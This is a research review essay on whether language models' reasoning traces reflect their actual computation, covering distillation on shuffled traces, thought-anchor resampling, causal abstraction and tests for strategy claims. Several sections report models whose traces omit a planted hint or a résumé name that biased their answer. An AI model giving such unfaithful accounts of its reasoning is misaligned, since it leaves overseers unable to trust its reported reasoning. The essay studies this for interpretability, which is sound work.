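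The shuffled traces, which contain the same steps as the originals in the wrong order, are the most useful for judging what a model's style shows about its reasoning. After training on them, the model had learned the language of exploration and wrote long responses with even more reasoning keywords than the model trained on intact traces, but it performed no better than it had before training. More than 92 percent of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

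In the keyword experiment, a student trained on traces without "wait" and similar words kept about two thirds of the improvement. It may have learned to change course without using those words. Counting them would suggest that it explores less than the student trained on shuffled traces, although it solves more problems.

These results come from a 32B model that had already learned to follow instructions. A 1.5B model may depend more on the content of its training traces because it has less prior knowledge to fill gaps in them.

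### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Natural-language traces are hard to check for validity. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a path. The trace recorded every step of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. A program could therefore check whether each step in a model's own trace was a valid move in the search.

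For a second set of models, the researchers randomly swapped the traces so that every maze came with a trace from a different maze, but they kept each maze's correct final path. They trained the models on 500,000 examples of either narrow mazes without loops or more open mazes with randomly placed walls, and tested them on 1,000 mazes of each type.

| Training data | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
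|---|---|---|
| Narrow mazes, paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Narrow mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Open mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Open mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they found at least as many correct paths as the other models, and often many more. For the models trained on correct traces, only 81.1 percent of correct paths on the open mazes followed a valid trace. Further training with reinforcement learning raised these models' accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent but lowered that share to 43.4 percent.

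It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. They may give the network extra positions in which to compute, or teach it something about mazes in general. When the researchers swapped varying shares of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100 percent. They conclude from this that consistency matters more than meaning. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore the content of traces if they are always irrelevant, but not if they are relevant half the time.

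This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, where steps from other problems pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model. But Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole, internally coherent traces, while Li and colleagues assembled traces from unrelated pieces. The maze models also learned everything from 500,000 examples, whereas the language model had fewer than 5,000 and may already have learned to rely on what it had written.

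Results on other toy tasks suggest the opposite. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that reducing the reasoning to numbers and symbols has little effect on accuracy in problems such as multiplication. The reasoning in these problems seems mainly to store intermediate results, so its content matters regardless of wording. The baker's problem is closer to multiplication than to a maze, since the model needs the number 36 before it can subtract 20.

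The maze experiment shows that training on traces can improve a model even if their apparent meaning contributes nothing. Better scores after distillation therefore do not show that a student reasons the way its traces suggest. The traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B may still be meaningful, since that model started from a network with extensive knowledge of language and mathematics and trained on traces that belonged to their problems. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same types of data, which makes the effect less likely to be specific to models trained from scratch, although this test also used mazes.

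### Whether a distilled model depends on its own reasoning

If a student has learned more than style, its answers should depend on what it writes. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested this by changing one part of the text at a time and checking whether accuracy changed. They substituted random reasoning for either the reasoning trace or the written solution that follows it, or added a misleading suggestion to the question. They call the ideal pattern a causal chain, in which the answer depends on the reasoning but not on the suggestion.

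Distilled models came no closer to this ideal than ordinary language models and often had the same weaknesses. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers did better. This agrees with the hybrid experiment, where the two kinds of training also had different results, and gives some support to the view that distilled models copy the form of reasoning more readily than its function.

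The test has a serious limitation, however, because it keeps the rest of the text fixed. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace never had a significant effect on accuracy in the six tasks reported, whereas replacing the written solution always did. On addition problems, for example, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 99.4 percent when the trace was replaced and to 27.8 percent when the solution was replaced. The trace may still have been essential for writing the solution, but once the solution is written, the model can take the answer from it.

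Random replacements also penalise models that recover well, as they did in the older editing studies. The large differences in recovery that Li and Goyal found could therefore affect which models appear to have a good causal structure.

The classification is also sensitive to small changes. A misleading suggestion significantly lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition, by 1.8 percentage points, so the model missed the ideal pattern, but on multiplication the drop was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and the model met the ideal. A distilled model in a worse category may therefore differ only slightly from one in a better category. Resampling each model's own steps and having it continue from there to an answer would more fairly measure how much its answers depend on its reasoning.

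## What a causal effect of a step does and does not say about cognition

Suppose a step effect is beyond doubt. The model wrote the step itself, the researchers sampled plenty of rollouts, and the step clearly makes the correct answer more likely. Getting from there to a claim about how the model reasons takes three more assumptions:

1. The step changes the answer because of what it says.
2. The model wrote the step for the reason the text suggests, so that a plan comes from planning and a "Wait" from doubt.
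3. The same process is at work in other samples and on other problems.

Rollouts show what happens after a step but not why the model wrote it. Rollouts on one problem also provide little evidence about what the model would do on another.

### Different processes, same effects

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use the Catalan numbers to show that a list of intermediate results does not determine the computation behind it. This sequence appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Imagine two networks that write it out to find the sixth number. The first multiplies numbers from opposite ends of the list and adds the products:

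$$1\times14+1\times5+2\times2+5\times1+14\times1=42$$

The second network multiplies the latest number by a ratio, which is 3 at this point, so it calculates $14\times3=42$.

Suppose each network writes the correct number, 14, in 80 percent of runs, writes 15 in the rest, and makes no other mistakes. In both networks, the value before this step is 0.8. Writing 14 raises it to 1, an effect of +0.2, and writing 15 lowers it to 0, an effect of −0.8. Every other step has an effect of zero. The two profiles are identical, although only the first network uses the 2 and the 5 to calculate the last number.

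Researchers could distinguish the networks by recording their exact answers instead of only whether they are correct. After a 15, the first network answers 44 and the second answers 45. Researchers could also distinguish them by changing the 2 to a 3 by hand, because the first would then answer 47 and the second would still answer 42. Resampling cannot produce this comparison because neither network would write that 3 itself.

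Conversely, a single process can have different effects on easy and hard problems. If a model multiplies two numbers without checking the result and makes an error with probability $s$, the value before the multiplication is $1-s$. A correct result therefore has an effect of $s$, and an error has an effect of $-(1-s)$. In the table, a step counts as an anchor if its effect is at least 0.2 in either direction.

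| | Easy numbers | Hard numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip | 2% | 40% |
| Effect of a correct result | +0.02 | +0.40 |
| Effect of a slip | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Anchors per 100 traces | 2 | 100 |
| Share of anchors with a positive effect | 0% | 60% |

The model's traces have hardly any anchors on easy numbers, and all of them are harmful, while every trace on hard numbers has one and most are helpful. Someone who saw only these scores could think they came from two models with different styles.

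### Moving a biased trace into a prompt without the hint

A step can also have a real effect without showing why the model wrote it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al.) builds on tests by Turpin et al. (2023) and Chen et al. (2025), which showed that a hint in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its trace.

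The researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some prompts added a hint in favour of a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 problems on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked out one trace that reached the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They then moved these traces into new prompts:

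1. Cut the trace after a given sentence.
2. Paste everything up to that point into a prompt with the same question and no hint.
3. Sample 100 continuations and count how many end in the hinted answer.
4. Repeat this for every sentence in the trace.

With the hint gone, any extra support for the wrong answer must come from the copied sentences. *Thought Branches* reports that this support usually built up gradually over the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider a conclusion.

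The size of the build-up is of limited use as evidence because the original researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an informal replication, calculates from the original data that the share of hinted answers rose from 30 to 99 percent on 28 of the questions. A final share near 100 percent is expected, since a model that continues from a finished argument for B will nearly always answer B. Du and colleagues also found a gradual climb in most of the wrong answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave in thinking mode without a hint in the prompt, so the pattern is not specific to hints.

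*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier blog post about the experiment, provides better evidence by comparing token probabilities with and without the hint. The sentences that most increased support for the wrong answer tended to be the ones the hint affected most.

A search for thought anchors can miss a gradual effect entirely. If a total rise of 69 percentage points is spread evenly over a trace of 30 sentences, each sentence adds about 2 points. A search with a threshold of 20 points will then find no real anchor, even though the trace as a whole has changed the answer almost completely.

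### A real cause and a poor account

The copied sentences change the answers of a model that has not seen the hint, so they are causes of the answer. But they explain it poorly because they leave out why the model wrote them and not others. Suppose a prompt for the baker's problem hints that the answer is 12, and the model then writes that 3 × 12 is 32. A reader could correctly attribute the wrong answer to this arithmetic error, but could not tell from the trace that the hint had made the error more likely.

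Close reading may not reveal the bias. In informal tests for the blog post, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B found no fault with the hinted traces. Frontier models often accepted the flawed arguments too, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A classifier using only word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted traces with 65 to 75 percent accuracy, so the text contained some signs of the hint, but these were statistical patterns rather than errors a reader could point to.

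Macar and colleagues see these traces mainly as biased but genuine reasoning. If a model adopted the hinted answer and then made up a justification, hints should usually change the answer, but more than 80 percent of the time they do not. This is a fair argument about hints in general, but it is weaker for the selected traces, in which the model gave the hinted answer. The transplant cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a good made-up justification would also lead a model without the hint to the same answer.

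The transplant also does not show when the original model's answer became fixed. In Du and colleagues' forum experiment, where the hint stayed in the prompt, the verdict was often predictable from the start. Resampling the MMLU traces with the hint still in place would show whether their answers were also predictable that early.

The same problem arises without planted hints. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and varied only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The model wrote some influential sentences, such as the remark that a candidate's earlier role was too senior, more often for some names than for others. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision, although models virtually never mention such biases in their traces. That figure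 may be too high because it comes from a regression, in which a sentence that only states the decision would also seem to carry the effect.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) also find unfaithful traces on ordinary questions. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" This is a useful check because "yes" cannot be the right answer to both questions, however convincing each trace may be.

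Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any readable summary of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out. By the usual standard, at least 80 percent of the traces from three small models were unfaithful. Yet replacing these traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, so the text still affected some answers.

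They also sampled many traces per question. When Gemma-3-4B was given a professor's hint, at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint close to 90 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence for their view. If every trace had an independent 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89 percent of the time, and the traces that left it out would be no more informative. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces is reasonable, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs to know about the hint in either case.

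### The same traces in two smaller models

The informal replication copied the 14B model's traces into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. As a control, it also copied traces in which the 14B model had reached the correct answer without a hint.

| Target model | Hinted answer: no trace | Hinted answer: full hinted trace | Correct answer: no trace | Correct answer: full correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
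| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.6% | 92.5% | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 77.1% | 36.4% | 84.1% |

The results for individual problems suggest that Qwen3-1.7B tended to resist whichever trace contradicted the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer was right. On 18 of 35 problems, it followed both the hinted and the correct trace. On seven, it mostly rejected the hinted trace and followed the correct one. Without any trace, it had given the correct answer to those seven problems 49 percent of the time and the hinted answer 1 percent. On another six, it mostly rejected the correct trace and followed the hinted one. Without any trace, it had given the correct answer to those six 5 percent of the time and the hinted answer 34 percent. This tendency may explain why the model looks more sceptical of biased reasoning in the averages.

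The DeepSeek model followed both traces on 29 of the 35 problems. The replication suggests that distillation may weaken a model's convictions, but Qwen3-1.7B is also distilled. A more likely reason is that the 1.5B and 14B DeepSeek models learned from the same teacher, so the copied text was closer to what the smaller model would have written. The groups of problems are small, and the author formed them after seeing the results. Still, they show how an average can suggest a difference in critical thinking when the models may differ only in which answers they favour at the start.

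### Tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues propose an explanation of how a trace can be essential to an answer without explaining it. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each reset. The person has to write down whatever they will need later, but most of their work never reaches the board, and they might write in a code that only they understand.

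A language model is in a similar position. If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ tokens and $M$ is the network, then

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new token goes at the end. The text is the only thing that carries information from one token to the next. Software usually keeps some earlier activations to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore regard the tokens as the stored state of a computation. A state has to contain what the next step needs, and it does not have to describe how the last step worked.

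The state may also not mean what it appears to mean. A system could add 10 to every Catalan number, write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 again before each calculation. Every number would look wrong to a reader, but the system would still correctly calculate the next Catalan number, 42.

The point about missing work is convincing, and it fits both the hint experiments and the two networks with identical step effects. The idea that traces use private codes is more speculative. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that training on human language leads models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. The replication gives this some support, because Qwen3-1.7B often moved towards the answer that a DeepSeek model's trace supported. That would have been very unlikely if only the DeepSeek model could read the trace's argument. The evidence is limited because both models have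 Qwen ancestry and might share unusual ways of using words.

### The case against human terms

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even the phrase "reasoning trace" is misleading. They discuss the "aha moment" that DeepSeek-AI described in one of its models. A person's "aha" may signal a sudden change of mind, but they argue that when a model writes the word, the next pass through the network differs only in having one more token in its input.

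They also argue that trace length is a poor measure of effort. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls, where the solution is trivial. Student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces were more accurate than those trained on clearer alternatives, but participants in human studies rated R1's traces the least interpretable. Showing people a trace also made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

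The last finding is a good practical reason to avoid words such as "thinking", but the argument about "aha" goes too far. Activations can change before the model writes "aha", and the word may reflect that change, as it seemed to when DeepSeek-R1 identified a difference between versions of Python. We need experiments to tell whether it does in a given case, because the word's human associations can't show this.

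Kambhampati and colleagues object only to reading traces as explanations. They explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model, and cite Bogdan and colleagues' work as an example. Valmeekam and colleagues, who trained models on swapped maze traces, also allow that traces may be interpretable to researchers who study the mechanism. Their criticism applies much more directly to Sharma's "reasoning personalities" than to the step effects.

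### The case for sentences

Defenders of sentence-level analysis argue from the scale of the computation. Older interpretability methods usually examine a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model makes thousands of passes and feeds the output of each into the next. Bogdan and colleagues consider single passes too fine-grained for studying this process and recommend sentences as an intermediate level of abstraction. Macar and colleagues said in a conference talk that the trace is to a reasoning model what activations are to a single pass.

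The view of tokens as state strengthens this argument. If the text carries everything from one token to the next, researchers who control the text control everything that earlier steps pass to later ones. They can also read and replace the text exactly, which is much harder to do with a concept inside the network. For a question such as "What would the model have answered without this plan?", a sentence-level account may be enough.

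Macar and colleagues add that a model facing a complex task has to write down its goals and conclusions because it cannot do all the work in one pass. The blog post gives a similar explanation for why models don't mention hints. Writing out a calculation produces a number the model needs later, while mentioning the professor usually produces nothing useful. If this is right, traces should be more informative about calculations a model could not do in one pass than about influences that act directly from the prompt. Grade-school arithmetic would then be a poor place to look for strategies, since a model may need to write down very little of what determines its answer.

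### What a match between levels requires

To describe a network as following a strategy is to claim that a simple algorithm and a complicated network match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what such a match requires. The researcher first assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of variables in the network, and may leave some network variables unused. A function $\tau$ translates the state of the network into the state of the algorithm, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions in the same way. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

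$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)\big)=\text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and "Solve" gives the state each ends up in. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

For the baker's problem, the algorithm might have one variable for the total number of rolls and another for the number left after subtracting 20. Suppose researchers think they have found the activations that hold the total. They run the network on the original problem and on a version with 5 dozen rolls, then copy those activations from the second run into the first. If they are right, the network should answer 40 instead of 16, because 60 − 20 = 40. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and its accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the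 answer the algorithm predicts.

An "exploratory" strategy would also need an algorithm, which might have a variable for confidence in the current approach and a rule to try another when confidence is low. Copying the activations that represent confidence from a trace that is about to switch approaches into one that isn't should then make the second trace switch. The hesitation features that Hu and colleagues found do not yet meet this standard. Removing them made "Wait" rarer and responses shorter, but the experiments did not test whether the model tried fewer approaches.

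Step effects support a much simpler abstraction. Geiger and colleagues treat behavioural tests as a chain of two variables, the input and the output. When a step is resampled, the input is the text so far and the output is the answer. The hint experiment adds the trace as a middle variable, which the hint affects and which in turn affects the answer. Both are legitimate causal models, but neither has a variable for anything inside the network.

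A match between a network and an algorithm can also be too easy to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also reports 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy for untrained, randomly initialised language models on a task that requires working out which person a sentence refers to. A complicated translation can itself perform the computation that researchers then attribute to the network.

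Researchers therefore need to restrict the translation in advance, for example to linear functions, and check that it fails on an untrained network. They should also test rival algorithms, because Sutter and colleagues note that several can match the same network. Reasoning models sample their outputs, but the definition by Geiger and colleagues covers deterministic systems, so an experiment has to fix the random choices or compare whole distributions of outcomes.

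### Tests for a claim about strategy

Few studies could establish a full causal abstraction for a long trace, but simpler tests can catch the most likely errors. The first five tests below need only samples from the models and can support a claim about habits, but a claim about mechanism also requires the sixth. Sharma's comparison of the two small models reports none of these tests.

1. Compare the models on the same problems, at matched accuracy. Otherwise a difference in difficulty can look like a difference in style, as it did with the easy and hard multiplications. Choosing problems that both models solve 25 to 75 percent of the time is not enough, since one model could succeed 30 percent of the time and the other 70.

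2. Use enough rollouts for the smallest effect that the claim depends on, and check prominent steps with fresh ones. This guards against anchors that are only noise. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points takes roughly 25 times as many rollouts as detecting one of 10, so gradual effects have to be measured over longer stretches of text.

3. Analyse the results problem by problem. This avoids counting steps from one trace as independent evidence. An average can also hide opposite patterns, like those in Qwen3-1.7B's responses to the copied traces.

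4. Repeat the measurement with new random seeds and on other tasks. This prevents researchers from mistaking a feature of one sample or dataset for a trait of the model. As the invented legal cases suggested, a profile from mathematics may not apply elsewhere.

5. Predict a new behaviour before measuring it. Almost any set of scores will fit some description of a model's style after the fact. If Qwen3-0.6B really is more exploratory, it should try a different approach more often when its first one fails, on problems that played no part in the original comparison.

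6. Change the proposed mechanism inside the network and see whether the profile shifts as predicted. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect. This rules out the possibility that the scores reflect only a habit of wording, provided that the intervention changes which approaches the model tries as well as how often it writes "Wait".
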